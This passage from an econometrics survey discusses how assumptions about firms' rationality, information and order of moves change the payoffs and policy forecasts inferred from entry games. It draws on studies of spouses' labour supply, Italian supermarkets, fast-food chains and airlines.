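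In the running example, this assumption sets a maximum but no minimum for the competition effects, the reverse of level-1 rationality. Both firms can profit together in a share q₁ × q₂ of markets, which must be at least 0.095, the share that both entered. If the two effects are equal, each can be anything from just above 0 to 0.5.

### Expecting the worst

A firm may have no idea how likely its rival is to enter. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a theory for people who can't attach probabilities to events. In one version, called maxmin play, they judge each action by its worst possible result. In the entry game, the worst that can happen to an entrant is that its rival enters too, so a firm enters only if its monopoly profit exceeds its competition effect.

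Nobody enters a contested market under this rule, but contested markets account for only a small part of the difference from Nash play. With effects of 0.5, the share of empty markets rises from 25.0% to 47.8%. Only 3.7 points of that increase come from contested markets. The other 19.1 points come from markets where one firm could profit alone and the other would lose money in any case. The first firm stays out because it doesn't work out that its rival will. (In a variant called strategic ambiguity aversion, to which the section on policy forecasts returns, it does.)

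Suppose the analyst doesn't know average monopoly profit, as is usual in applied work. A maxmin firm enters 30.9% of markets whether the average is 0 and the competition effect is 0.5, the average is 1 and the effect is 1.5, or the average is −0.5 and there is no effect. The analyst can therefore learn only the difference between the two numbers. Varying the rival's convenience doesn't help, because a maxmin firm ignores it. Kashaev and Salcedo prove that this holds even with large support, and that the analyst recovers only each firm's payoff in its worst case.

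An analyst who assumed Nash play would find that Firm 1 enters just as often when Firm 2 is certain to enter as when Firm 2 is certain to stay out. The analyst would naturally conclude that the firms don't compete, when in fact each stays out of many markets in case the other enters.

In the running example, the analyst knows that monopoly profits average 0, so assuming maxmin play does give an estimate. Firm 1 enters 40.4% of markets and Firm 2 enters 44.1%, which implies effects of 0.24 and 0.15. If profits were independent across firms, both would enter 17.8% of markets, far above the observed 9.5%. But an analyst who lets the firms' monopoly profits be correlated gets a perfect fit with a correlation of about −0.52, and so attributes to unobserved profits a pattern that competition produced.

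Kashaev and Salcedo show that rationalizable, cooperative and maxmin play all give the same value for one payoff parameter, the effect of the excluded variable, such as how much a kilometre of distance costs a firm. Extra distance shifts a firm's profit by the same amount whichever rule the firm follows.

These results need variables that take extreme values. *Identification of semiparametric discrete outcome models with bounded covariates* (Kashaev, 2018) shows that a normally distributed shock can serve the same purpose. Suppose a firm's hidden profit is normal and distance shifts its average. Then two different patterns of behaviour can't produce the same outcome frequencies at every distance, even if distances vary only within a short range. The frequencies therefore determine, in principle, what the firm does at every level of hidden profit, and the analyst can treat that profit as an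 observed variable with unlimited range. With a real sample, the analyst has to extrapolate using the assumed normal distribution, and small errors in the frequencies could become large errors in the result.

### Moving in turn

In a Stackelberg game, Firm 1 decides first, anticipating how Firm 2 will respond once it sees the decision. If each firm's entry lowers the other's profit and staying out earns nothing, the order of moves matters only in contested markets, where the leader enters. The order then acts as a selection rule, and an analyst who knows it can recover both competition effects.

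The order of moves matters more when the effects have opposite signs, because it can determine whether a market is served at all. In a contested market, it determines only which firm provides the service. In the earlier example of an imitator, 3.7% of markets had no pure equilibrium, because Firm 1 wanted to enter only without Firm 2 and Firm 2 only with Firm 1. If Firm 1 moves first in these markets, it stays out because Firm 2 would follow and make entry unprofitable for Firm 1. Firm 2 then stays out too, and the market remains empty. If Firm 2 moves first, it stays out and Firm 1 enters alone.

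Letting one firm move first can also produce outcomes that no simultaneous game would. Suppose Firm 1 has a shop in the next town that would lose 0.2 if Firm 2 opened here alone. Firm 1 would lose 0.1 by entering here, and Firm 2 can profit only if it has the market to itself. As leader, Firm 1 enters at a loss of 0.1 to avoid a loss of 0.2. If the firms chose simultaneously, the only equilibrium would be Firm 2 entering alone.

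A leader's choices therefore reveal information that a follower's do not. A follower takes the leader's action as given, so its choices reveal only how much that action changes its gain from entering. A leader influences what the follower does, so it has to consider how the follower would affect it if it enters and if it stays out. This lets an analyst estimate the two effects separately.

Fewer studies estimate sequential games than simultaneous ones. Wang and Graham (2009) proposed an estimator and used it to study where German siblings choose to live, and Yoon (2020) studied identification when later movers see earlier moves. In the recursive model, already in common use by 1985, one spouse decides independently and the other responds. Bjorn and Vuong (1985) showed that this model is a sequential (Stackelberg) game whose leader doesn't care what the follower does.

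### The same couples under three rules

The couples data show how much these assumptions can matter. In Bjorn and Vuong's Nash estimates, a wife's job lowered her husband's gain from working by 1.01 standard deviations of the unobserved part of that gain, and a husband's job raised his wife's gain by 2.40 standard deviations. The first estimate was only marginally significant, with a t-statistic of 1.8, while the second had a t-statistic of 7.8.

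Bjorn (1986), in *Games in Econometrics with Applications to Labor Economics*, fitted three models to the same 2,020 couples, with more detailed controls for children's ages and the wife's age. One model assumed Nash play, one let the husband decide first, and one let the wife decide first. In the versions he preferred, a spouse's job affects the other's value of staying at home but not the wage the other could earn. The table gives the estimates at the best-fitting correlation between the spouses' unobserved gains, with t-statistics in brackets. A log-likelihood closer to zero means a better fit.

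| Model | Effect of wife's job on husband's gain from working | Effect of husband's job on wife's gain from working | Correlation | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | −0.97 (2.4) | +2.63 (11.8) | −0.91 | −1514.6 |
| Husband first | +1.82 (2.2) | −1.12 (1.9) | −0.45 | −1514.9 |
| Wife first | +1.04 (5.9) | −2.46 (13.5) | 0.71 | −1513.3 |

Both effects change sign between the Nash model and the other two, but the fit hardly changes. The data are about five times as probable under the best of the three models as under the worst, which is a small difference for 2,020 couples. Classical tests can't choose between the models because none contains another as a special case. The leader models implied that a wife's job made work more attractive to her husband, and Bjorn suggested that husbands would be embarrassed to stay at home while their wives worked. The Nash estimates have the opposite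 sign, so they would not have needed that explanation.

The reversal depends on the solution concept, but also on the controls and on whether the spouses' unobserved gains can be correlated. When Bjorn assumed no correlation, all three models gave a positive effect on husbands and a negative one on wives, although neither Nash estimate was significant. Allowing a correlation reversed both signs in the Nash model only. With simpler controls, Bjorn and Vuong's version had given the reversed signs even without a correlation.

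A likely reason for this instability is that the data contain little information about how spouses affect each other. Only 77 of the 2,020 husbands were out of work, and 62% of their wives worked, the same share as among the wives of working husbands. Each model can reproduce this lack of association by offsetting one spouse's effect against the other's, or against the correlation, and the rule of play determines which combination fits best.

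Some estimates changed little with the solution concept. A child aged one or two lowered the wife's gain from working by 0.65 in the Nash model, 0.68 when the husband moved first and 0.73 when the wife moved first. But the effect of the husband's education on his own gain from working changed from 0.14 in the Nash model to −0.07 when the wife moved first, and both estimates were statistically significant.

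Bjorn also tried a wife-first model in which the husband's job could affect the wage she was offered. He dropped that effect because its t-statistic was only 1.5. But including it improved the log-likelihood from −1513.3 to −1506.3, far more than chance would explain for one extra parameter. Either the effect belongs in the model, which would make the wife-first version clearly the best of the three, or the numerical search for the simpler version stopped before finding its best fit.

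### Mistakes

Under all the rules so far, players carry out their plans perfectly. Quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, adds a random error to the payoff a player attaches to each action. Players usually choose better actions more often than worse ones. As in Nash equilibrium, each player correctly anticipates how often the others will choose each action, but may not choose the best response.

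In the most common version, the logit, Firm 1 enters with probability

p₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(m₁ − c₁p₂))),

where p₂ is the probability that Firm 2 enters. Firm 2 has a matching formula. The number λ measures precision. At λ = 0 each firm tosses a coin, and as λ grows the firms' behaviour approaches a Nash equilibrium.

Allowing for mistakes doesn't always rule out multiple equilibria. Suppose each of two firms earns 0.25 as a monopolist, and a rival's entry lowers its profit by 0.5. Each firm entering half the time is then a quantal response equilibrium at any λ, and it is the only one if λ is below 8. At λ = 10 there are two more, in which one firm enters about 86% of the time and the other about 14%.

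Quantal response equilibrium fits many experiments well, but Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2008) showed in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that it can fit any choice frequencies in a single game if the analyst doesn't restrict the errors. Suppose Firm 1 would gain 1 on average by entering, yet enters only one time in ten. Let the error in its payoff from entering be −1.1 nine times in ten and +9.9 the rest of the time. These errors average zero, and Firm 1 enters only when the error is +9.9, which is one time in ten. A similar construction works for any payoffs and any entry rate between 0 and 1, so a good fit in one game is no evidence that the theory is right unless the analyst restricts the errors.

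Restrictions on the errors let the theory rule out some behavior again. If the errors for entering and staying out are independent draws from the same distribution, their difference is as likely to be positive as negative. A firm then enters more than half the time only if it expects to gain from entering, which rules out the example above. The analyst can also assume that the errors follow the same distribution in every market, in which case entry must become more frequent whenever the expected gain rises. The strongest common restriction is to assume a specific formula, such as the logit.

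Variation in the rival's behaviour can then reveal payoffs. Suppose Firm 1's payoffs are the same in two groups of markets, but Firm 2 enters 30% of the time in one group and 70% in the other because its own costs differ. Firm 1 enters 60% of the time in the first group and 50% in the second. If the errors are symmetric, an entry rate of exactly 50% means that Firm 1 expects to break even, so m₁ = 0.7c₁. The magnitudes depend on the assumed error distribution. With logit errors, m₁ is about 0.71 and c₁ about 1.01 in units of 1/λ. A single group would give only one equation for the two unknowns, m₁ and c₁.

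If monopoly profits also vary across markets in ways the analyst can't see, mistakes make competition look weaker. Suppose each firm's errors are normal and vary as much as its monopoly profit. In markets that Firm 2 is certain to enter, Firm 1 enters when m₁ plus its error exceeds 0.5. An analyst who attributes all the variation to monopoly profits would estimate c₁ at 0.35 instead of 0.5.

*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the logit version to recover payoffs in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. This is inverse reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning that infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. In the model, each player receives a bonus for randomising, which leads to the logit formula. The bonus also guarantees a single equilibrium, so there is no selection problem.

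The logarithm of the ratio between two choice probabilities is then proportional to the difference in expected payoff between the two actions, so each player's choice frequencies give linear equations in the payoffs. If both players have ten actions, there are 18 equations for a payoff table with 100 entries. Liao and colleagues therefore assume that the payoffs are weighted sums of a few known features, with unknown weights. They prove that the weights are uniquely determined exactly when there are as many independent equations as weights. Otherwise they estimate the set of weights that fit, and they show that this estimate converges to the true set at the usual statistical rate, so four times as much data halves the error.

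They extend the method to games with several stages, in which the players' actions change the state of the world. Observing play in many states adds equations, as variation in Firm 2's costs did in the entry example. The entry game is not zero-sum, so each firm has its own payoffs and there are more unknowns than in a zero-sum game. The method also requires the analyst to supply the precision of the players' choices. If the analyst sets it at twice its true value, the recovered payoffs are half their true size.

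## What if players observe private signals or do not know their rivals' payoffs?

Most of the rules so far changed how firms choose while leaving them fully informed about each other's profits. Complete information is a separate assumption about what firms know, and an analyst can get either one wrong without the other.

Suppose each firm in the running example knows only its own monopoly profit. It then enters when that profit exceeds 0.209, the equilibrium threshold found earlier, which happens in 41.7% of markets. Neither firm can react to the other's profit, so their decisions are independent. Both enter in 17.4% of markets and neither does in 34.0%. An analyst who assumes complete information and estimates average monopoly profit can fit these frequencies perfectly with an average of −0.21 and no competition effect, although the true effect is 0.5. The analyst misses the effect by looking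 for firms that avoid each other market by market, which these firms can't do without knowing each other's profits.

The opposite mistake is easier to notice, because firms that knew only their own, independent profits would enter together far more often than firms do in the artificial data.

Magnolfi and Roncoroni (2020), in *Estimation of Discrete Games with Weak Assumptions on Information*, measured the first kind of error in a similar game with evenly spread profits and a true effect of 0.5. They assumed complete information and inferred the effect from the frequency of joint entry. Their estimate was 0.36 when only one firm actually knew both profits, and 0.2 when each firm knew only its own.

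### Signals that it pays to obey

Even with complete information, firms may receive signals that coordinate their choices, such as a planning notice or a consultant's advice. Robert Aumann introduced correlated equilibrium in 1974 to describe play coordinated by such signals. Each player privately receives a recommended action, and everyone knows how often each combination of recommendations occurs. These frequencies form a correlated equilibrium if no player, having seen only its own recommendation, expects to gain by deviating while the others follow theirs. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the recommendations are independent, so a player learns nothing about the others' recommendations from its own.

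In the earlier market where each monopoly profit is half the competition effect, a firm gains 0.25 if it enters alone and loses 0.25 if both enter. Let b be the probability that both firms are told to enter, s₁ the probability that only Firm 1 is, and s₂ the probability that only Firm 2 is. When Firm 1 is told to enter, obeying is optimal only if 0.25·s₁ − 0.25·b is at least zero, so b can't exceed s₁. Likewise, b can't exceed s₂. Since the three probabilities add to at most one, b is at most 1/3.

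Drawing one card from a shuffled deck of three reaches this limit. The cards are marked "both enter", "only Firm 1 enters" and "only Firm 2 enters", and each firm learns only its own instruction. A firm told to enter thinks its rival is equally likely to enter or stay out, so it expects to break even and has no reason to disobey. A firm told to stay out knows that its rival is entering.

| Rule of play in this market | Largest probability that both enter | What sets the limit |
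|---|---|---|
| Pure Nash equilibrium | 0 | either firm would rather leave |
| Nash equilibrium with mixing | 1/4 | each firm enters half the time, independently |
| Correlated equilibrium | 1/3 | a firm told to enter must break even on average |
| Rationalizability | 1 | each firm may always wrongly expect to be alone |

The difference between 1/3 and 1 comes from what firms believe. In a correlated equilibrium, firms know how often their recommendations clash, so their beliefs are correct on average, even though the firms sometimes get a bad outcome.

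*Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium* (Brandl, 2026) gives a more abstract argument for correlated equilibrium. It considers rules that determine which recommendations to players are acceptable, vary continuously with payoffs and allow mixtures of acceptable recommendations. Correlated equilibrium is the only such rule that accepts at least one recommendation in every game, never recommends a dominated action, treats duplicate actions as interchangeable, and keeps recommendations that are acceptable in each of two games acceptable when players don't know which of the two they are in. This supports correlated equilibrium as a standard of coherent advice, but whether firms in a particular industry behave this way is an empirical question.

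### What the ordering does to identified sets

Each rule in the table permits every outcome distribution that the rule above it permits, so the identified set grows or stays the same as we move down the table. How much it grows depends on the data. In the artificial data, allowing mixed equilibria did not enlarge the set, because the observed share of empty markets ruled out mixing. Allowing correlated equilibria does enlarge it, because signals can lead both firms to enter some contested markets without leaving any contested market empty.

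In general, the probability that both firms enter a contested market is at most 1/(c₁/m₁ + c₂/m₂ − 1). Applying this limit to every contested market while matching all four frequencies gives the following values of c₂ for each c₁.

| c₁ | Pure Nash equilibrium | Correlated equilibrium | Rationalizability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.39 to about 0.50 | 0.39 to 0.57 |
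| 0.80 | none | none | 0.43 to 0.77 |
| 1.00 | none | none | 0.58 to 1.14 |

Unlike rationalizability, correlated equilibrium puts an upper bound on the competition effects. The larger the effects, the less often both firms can enter the same market in a correlated equilibrium, and in the artificial data both enter in 9.5% of markets. If both effects were 0.9, for example, the firms could enter together in at most 26% of contested markets, but they would have to do so in 61% to match the data.

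### When the analyst doesn't know what firms know

Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris extended the idea to players who may not know each other's payoffs. In a Bayes correlated equilibrium, an imaginary mediator sees every firm's profit and privately recommends an action to each. The analyst specifies the minimum each firm knows, usually its own profit. No firm expects to gain by disobeying, given that minimum and its recommendation.

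The mediator does not have to exist, because Bergemann and Morris proved that these equilibria produce exactly the behaviour that could arise in ordinary equilibrium if firms knew at least the stated minimum. A firm's extra information matters only through the action it leads to, so a recommendation to take that action can replace it. Conversely, any recommendation that a firm has an interest in following can itself serve as its extra information. The analyst can therefore cover every possible information structure (a description of who learns what, and how precisely) by solving one problem with linear constraints. *Identification in discrete choice models with imperfect information* (Gualdani and Sinha, 2019) uses the same result for a single chooser who may know more or less about her own options.

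In the running example, these weak assumptions still bound c₁ and c₂. Whatever Firm 1 knows, it must at least break even on average in the markets it enters. Its monopoly profits there, spread over all markets, must therefore average at least c₁ multiplied by 0.095, the share of markets where it meets Firm 2. Firm 1 enters 40.4% of markets. Even if these are the markets with its highest monopoly profits, the average is only 0.387, so c₁ is at most 4.1. The same calculation gives nearly the same maximum for c₂. If each firm knows its own profit, c₁ must also be at least 0.50 and c₂ at least 0.30, as under level-1 rationality.

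These limits leave out many of the concept's implications, so the sharp set may be smaller. They are much wider than the range of 0.50 to 0.68 that the analyst found for c₁ under pure Nash play and complete information. But they clearly improve on the limits from rationalizability, even though those assumed that firms knew each other's profits. Magnolfi and Roncoroni's simulation, with true effects of 0.5 and 1, shows the same pattern. The set is much larger than under Nash play with complete information, but it is bounded, while the level-1 and level-2 sets are not. It does not lie entirely inside the level-2 set, because level-2 rationality in this game relies on firms knowing each other's profits.

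### Italian supermarkets and shopping malls

Magnolfi and Roncoroni used Bayes correlated equilibrium to ask whether large malls drive out local supermarkets. Their data cover 484 local grocery markets in northern and central Italy at the end of 2013, of which 63 had a large mall. The players are cooperatives, independent Italian groups and French groups, and each decides whether to run at least one store of 1,500 square metres or more. Local authorities negotiate road and parking requirements privately with each firm, so it is unclear how much a chain knows about its rivals' costs.

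They estimated the model three times. One version assumes only that each chain knows at least its own profit, another assumes complete information and pure Nash play, and the last assumes that chains know nothing about each other's unobserved profits. The table shows some of the 95% ranges, in standard deviations of unobserved profit.

| | At least own profit known | Complete information | Only own profit known |
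|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of cooperatives on rivals | −5.30 to −1.11 | −2.40 to −0.73 | −0.55 to 0.47 |
| Effect of Italian groups on rivals | −6.11 to −1.69 | −2.45 to −1.34 | −1.08 to −0.29 |
| Effect of French groups on rivals | −7.12 to −1.55 | −3.46 to −0.39 | 1.73 to 3.51 |
| Effect of a large mall on Italian groups | −3.77 to 1.49 | −2.63 to −0.53 | −1.46 to −0.42 |
| Correlation of unobserved profits | 0.36 to 0.96 | 0.90 to 0.99 | assumed to be 0 |

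Assuming complete information leads to lower estimates of competition, as in the simulated example. A chain that knows its rivals' profits won't enter a market by misjudging them, so joint entry must mean that each chain could profit despite the other. If chains sometimes misjudge their rivals, the same joint entry is compatible with much stronger competition. The high correlation in the middle column arises for a similar reason. Chains that make similar choices might have similar profits or similar information, and assuming complete information rules out much of the second explanation.

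The last column is a poor test of private information because its model also assumes independent unobserved profits and a single equilibrium. Either assumption could be responsible for the implausible result that French groups make their rivals more profitable.

In theory, the complete-information set must lie inside the set from the model that assumes less, but several of the estimated ranges don't. Magnolfi and Roncoroni suggest that the cause is either sampling variation or a complete-information model so wrong that no payoffs fit it. If the second explanation is right, the ranges in the middle column are narrower because the model fits poorly, not because the data are informative.

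The policy exercise removed the mall from each of eight small markets with no supermarket. Because the model allows many outcomes, the exercise compared the highest probability the model allows for each outcome with and without the mall. Under complete information, removing the mall raises the highest probability that at least two chains enter by between 7 and 40 percentage points, which would favour restricting malls. Under the weaker assumption that chains know at least their own profits, the change is anywhere between −42 and +24 points. So the case for restricting malls depends on the assumption about information.

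One might object that removing a mall has no reason to change what chains know about each other. Bergemann, Benjamin Brooks and Morris developed a method that keeps this information, though unknown, the same with and without the mall. It narrowed the forecast ranges by about 20% on average. With this method, removing the mall lowered both ends of the range for the expected number of chains in most of the eight markets. Magnolfi and Roncoroni take this as a sign that malls may help local supermarkets, but the evidence is weak because, when the two ranges overlap, the actual number of chains can rise even though both ends of the range fall.

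More data would remove only part of the uncertainty. Fixing the payoffs at their best-fitting values shrank the forecast ranges by only about 30%, or 40% with information held fixed. The rest of the uncertainty comes from not knowing what information the chains have.

In *Discrete Games with Flexible Information Structures*, Grieco (2014) had earlier studied grocery stores with a less general model, in which firms observe part of each other's profits. He estimated the size of that part from the data, and he too found that stricter assumptions about information could give qualitatively misleading policy results.

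### When firms can see what their rivals did

In a Bayes correlated equilibrium, a firm can regret its choice. When the "both enter" card is drawn, each firm loses money and would leave if it could decide again. This is hard to believe of a restaurant or supermarket that has been open beside its competitor for years.

Koh (2022), in *Stable Outcomes and Information in Games*, uses Bayes stable equilibrium, in which each firm sees its rivals' actions, learns what it can from them, and still doesn't want to change its own. The recommended actions are public, so following them must be optimal for each recommended combination separately. Under Bayes correlated equilibrium, following them need only be optimal on average over the rivals' possible actions. Every Bayes stable equilibrium is therefore a Bayes correlated equilibrium, so requiring stability can't enlarge the identified set.

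In the market with the three cards, the largest probability that both enter is again 0. Koh proves that if each firm knows its own profit and its rivals' profits affect it only through their actions, the outcomes are exactly those of pure Nash equilibrium with complete information. This is because a firm that sees its rival's decision does not need to know its rival's profit. The applied studies that assumed pure Nash play may therefore not have needed complete information, at least in industries where firms can see each other's decisions and cheaply reverse their own.

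The concept allows outcomes beyond pure Nash equilibria when some firm doesn't know its own profit. Koh applied it to McDonald's and Burger King, partly because competitors are known to open near McDonald's to take advantage of its market research. The data cover about 54,940 urban census tracts in the United States in 2010. Of these, 74% had neither chain, 15% had only McDonald's, 6% had only Burger King, and 5% had both. The choices were persistent. A tract with a McDonald's still had one three years later 95% of the time, and a tract with a Burger King did 92% of the time.

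The results depended heavily on the minimum that Koh assumed the chains to know:

- **Nothing.** The effect of Burger King's presence on McDonald's could be anywhere from −1.83 to 1.62, so even its sign was unknown.
- **McDonald's knows its own profit, and Burger King may know nothing.** Burger King's presence costs McDonald's between 0.14 and 0.89, and McDonald's presence costs Burger King between 0.25 and 1.19.
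- **Each chain knows its own profit.** No payoffs fit the data, so the usual model of pure Nash play with complete information fails as well.

The middle assumption is plausible and gives useful answers. But the empty set might also come from a wrong profit formula or a wrong distribution of shocks, as Koh acknowledges. The persistence of outlets is also ambiguous evidence for the approach. Chains may stay where they are because they have no regrets, as Koh's concept requires, or because closing a restaurant is expensive.

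Koh reports that these sets have at most 5% of the volume of the corresponding Bayes correlated sets, where volume is the product of the widths of all the parameters' ranges. This overstates the gain for any single question, because with 12 parameters, making each range 22% narrower would reduce the volume to about 5%.

### Testing what players know, and letting them choose

Requiring firms to know more shrinks the set of Bayes correlated equilibria, so a claim about what they know can be tested. In *Testing Information Ordering for Strategic Agents*, Han, Kaido and Magnolfi (2024) specify the minimum that firms know, without specifying what else they know, and check whether the observed frequencies are too far from any that firms with at least that information could produce.

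They used it to ask whether an airline with a hub at an airport knows more than its competitors about which routes will be profitable. Their data cover 1,810 American routes in the first quarter of 2019 that touch at least one hub. They tested the hypothesis that the hub airline knows every competitor's unobserved profit, while each competitor knows at least its own. They divided the routes into 16 types and rejected the hypothesis in 2 types with a strict correction for multiple testing, or in 7 with a less strict one. All the rejections were in large markets or markets where the hub airline had a strong presence.

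Han and colleagues conclude that hub airlines know less about their competitors than the hypothesis assumes. But the rejection could also mean that the competitors don't know their own profits, which the hypothesis requires too. For the other market types, failing to reject doesn't show that the hub airline has the information, because behaviour can fall within the permitted range by chance or because the range is wide.

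In Jeong (2025), *An Empirical Framework for Discrete Games with Costly Information Acquisition*, each firm starts out uncertain about its own profit and can pay for a signal, with more precise signals costing more. The model draws on the theory of rational inattention. Matějka and McKay (2015) showed that, with a standard cost of information, a single decision-maker's choices follow a version of the logit formula. The odds of entering a market are the firm's average odds multiplied by exp(u/λ), where u is the profit from entering and λ is the price of information. A firm that enters 40% of otherwise similar markets would enter one worth 0.25 to it 52% of the time if λ is 0.5, and 89% of the time if λ is 0.1. The firm's choices look like those of a player who makes mistakes, because it limits how much it spends on information.

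Jeong shows that a variable affecting only one firm's profit can point identify both the payoffs and the cost of information in this model. This result requires assumptions that Magnolfi and Roncoroni avoid, including independent profit shocks and a specific form for the cost. Applied to U.S. airlines, the model implies that low-cost carriers acquire less precise information than other airlines, which fits their simpler business model. However, a carrier could also look inattentive because the analyst has left out something that matters to it, so that its choices respond only weakly to the profits the analyst calculates.

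### When a wider set is still useful

The Italian study answers some questions even under weak assumptions. It shows that supermarket chains hurt each other, because the ranges for all three competition effects are entirely negative, and each effect is larger than one standard deviation. The range for the effect of malls on supermarkets includes both positive and negative values, and the forecast for a ban on malls includes large changes in both directions. Assuming complete information would settle whether malls hurt supermarkets, but that assumption needs an independent reason to believe that the chains knew each other's costs.

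The ranges for payoffs can narrow when an observed variable moves profits more. Magnolfi and Roncoroni simulated a two-firm game with true effects of 1, in which an observed variable moved only one firm's profit. When the variable took the values −1, 0 and 1, the range for each effect was 0.82 to 2.19, even though the data came from firms with complete information. When it took the values −3, 0 and 3, the range was 0.88 to 1.06, and it was nearly the same when the simulated firms knew only their own profits. Shifts of three standard deviations in profit are rare, but where they exist, an analyst loses very little precision by not assuming what firms know.

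## How far can the choice of solution concept change a policy forecast?

The forecast for Italian malls became vaguer when the analyst assumed less about what the chains knew. A wrong assumption about how firms play can do more harm by producing a precise forecast with the wrong sign. Kashaev and Salcedo construct a case in which two rules of play generate exactly the same data, but a subsidy that helps under one rule backfires under the other.

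### Two rules, one set of frequencies

In their example, a firm that enters alone earns the competition effect, η, minus a cost shock drawn from a standard normal distribution. If both firms enter, each loses η and earns minus its cost shock. Unlike in the running example, a larger competition effect therefore also raises the payoff from entering alone. Whatever its rival does, a firm enters if its shock is below 0 and stays out if its shock is above η. A market is contested when both shocks lie between 0 and η.

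Suppose the true effect is 1 and the firms follow strategic ambiguity aversion, a rule that Mass analyses in *Strategies under Strategic Uncertainty* (2019). Each firm works out what its rival might rationally do, then chooses the action with the best worst-case profit across those possibilities. If Firm 2's shock is 1.3, Firm 1 knows that Firm 2 will stay out, so it enters whenever it can profit alone. A maxmin firm would stay out of some of these markets, because it ignores what it knows about its rival's profits. In a contested market, neither firm can rule out the other's entry, so both stay out.

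A market is then empty if both shocks exceed 1 (probability 0.159² = 0.025) or if it is contested (probability 0.341² = 0.117), for a total probability of 0.142. Both firms enter when both shocks are below 0, which happens a quarter of the time. The firms are identical, so each is alone in half of the remaining markets, or 0.304 of all markets.

Now suppose an analyst assumes pure Nash equilibrium, with the more profitable firm entering in contested markets. A market is then empty only if both shocks exceed η. For this to happen in 0.142 of markets, each shock must exceed η with probability 0.376, the square root of 0.142, so the analyst infers η = 0.315. Joint entry still has probability 0.25, and the two firms are still equally likely to enter alone, so all four frequencies match exactly.

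If the analyst assumes Nash play, some effect between zero and the true value must fit the observed share of empty markets. At the true effect, Nash play predicts too few empty markets, because contested markets are served. At an effect of zero, it predicts that a quarter of markets are empty, which is too many. Kashaev and Salcedo prove this result for any distribution of shocks that treats the two firms alike.

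The error grows with the true effect. When being alone in a market is worth more, more markets are contested and therefore empty, and an analyst who assumes Nash equilibrium concludes that being alone is worth little. A true effect of 2 would give an estimate of 0.06, and the estimate would never exceed 0.38, whatever the true effect.

Knowing that firms follow strategic ambiguity aversion would not settle the matter either. With an effect of 0.41, more markets are empty because neither firm could profit there and fewer are empty because they are contested, but the total is again 0.142. The table gives the three cases, with the effect of a subsidy in the last row.

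| | Ambiguity aversion, effect 1 | Ambiguity aversion, effect 0.41 | Pure Nash, effect 0.315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.142 | 0.142 | 0.142 |
| Firm 1 only | 0.304 | 0.304 | 0.304 |
| Firm 2 only | 0.304 | 0.304 | 0.304 |
| Both | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Nobody, with the subsidy | 0.158 | 0.113 | 0.078 |

### A subsidy that empties markets

A government wants fewer markets without service, so it offers Firm 1 a payment of 0.5 for entering a market that Firm 2 does not enter. The Nash analyst expects Firm 1 to enter alone whenever its shock is below 0.815, up from 0.315. The chance that a market stays empty is then 0.208 × 0.376, so the analyst forecasts that the share of empty markets will fall from 14.2% to 7.8%. If the true effect is 1, the share instead rises to 15.8%.

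The subsidy matters only where Firm 1's shock is between 1 and 1.5, which is 9.2% of markets. Without the subsidy, Firm 1 would never enter these markets, and Firm 2 knows it. What happens next depends on Firm 2's shock:

- **Firm 2's shock is above 1.** Nobody served the market before. Firm 2 will still stay out, so Firm 1 takes the subsidy and enters. This adds service in 1.5% of all markets.
- **Firm 2's shock is between 0 and 1.** Firm 2 used to serve the market, safe in the knowledge that Firm 1 would stay away. Now Firm 1 might enter, so Firm 2 withdraws. Firm 1 doesn't enter either, because it would lose both the subsidy and money if Firm 2 came in. This removes service from 3.1% of all markets.
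- **Firm 2's shock is below 0.** Firm 2 enters as before.

If Firm 1's shock is 1.2 and Firm 2's is 0.5, for instance, Firm 1 could earn 0.3 alone with the subsidy and Firm 2 could earn 0.5 alone. One of them would enter under Nash play, but neither enters under strategic ambiguity aversion because the subsidy has made the market contested.

Comparing the first two groups shows when the subsidy backfires. Let Φ(x) be the probability that a standard normal shock falls below x. Firm 2's shock is above η with probability 1 − Φ(η), and between 0 and η with probability Φ(η) − 1/2. The subsidy does more harm than good if the second probability is larger, which requires Φ(η) > 3/4, or η above about 0.67. The size of the payment affects only how many markets are involved. With a true effect of 1, a larger payment makes the outcome worse, and an enormous one would leave 17.1% of markets empty, whereas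 the Nash analyst would expect it to fill every market.

Governments more often pay a fixed sum to any firm that enters. Kashaev and Salcedo show that this can backfire too. Suppose a lone firm earns 1.41 on average and a second entrant costs it 3.41. Without a subsidy, 81.4% of markets are empty, mostly because each firm fears the other will enter. Paying 0.1 to every entrant raises the share of empty markets to 82.6%, because more firms might now enter and that deters more of their rivals. The share falls below 81.4% once the payment exceeds about 0.55. Under pure Nash play, any market that had a firm without the payment would still have one with it.

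Firms this cautious are probably rare in settled industries, where a firm would notice that the rival it fears never arrives. But even a careful analyst could not reject pure Nash play with these data. The next section examines conditions that rule out such indistinguishable models.

An analyst who doesn't know how the firms play could instead assume only rationalizability. In this example, the data are then consistent with an effect either between 0.315 and 0.41 or of at least 1, and with any outcome in contested markets. The forecast share of empty markets under the subsidy is anywhere from 0 to 25%, a range that includes the true value but is too wide to decide whether to pay the subsidy.

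### Bajari's objection

An economist at the American competition authority has to predict how a merger will affect consumers before it happens, usually without experimental evidence. Models of games are useful partly because they allow such extrapolation. Bajari therefore objected that payoffs without a selection rule are not enough to simulate a policy. Without such a rule, the analyst also cannot check a model against new data, as Todd and Wolpin did when they tested a model of schooling against a subsidy experiment in Mexico.

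Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer replied that forecasting from a set of payoffs is no different in principle from forecasting with an ordinary estimate. An analyst can convert the estimate's margin of error into a range of policy effects, and can do the same with a set of payoffs. This answers part of the objection, but Aguirregabiria pointed out in the same discussion that behaviour under a new policy can remain undetermined even when the analyst knows every payoff exactly.

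The running example shows both sources of uncertainty. Suppose a government pays Firm 1 a subsidy of 0.5 whenever it enters, whether or not Firm 2 does, and the analyst wants to know how often Firm 2 will enter. Firm 2 currently enters 44.1% of markets. The firms play pure Nash equilibrium, so the data are consistent with the payoffs on the curve from (0.50, 0.50) to (0.68, 0.30).

| Competition effects (c₁, c₂) | Firm 2's entry rate if contested markets can go either way | Firm 2's entry rate if it keeps its present share of them |
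|---|---|---|
| (0.50, 0.50) | 36.8% to 40.4% | 40.4% |
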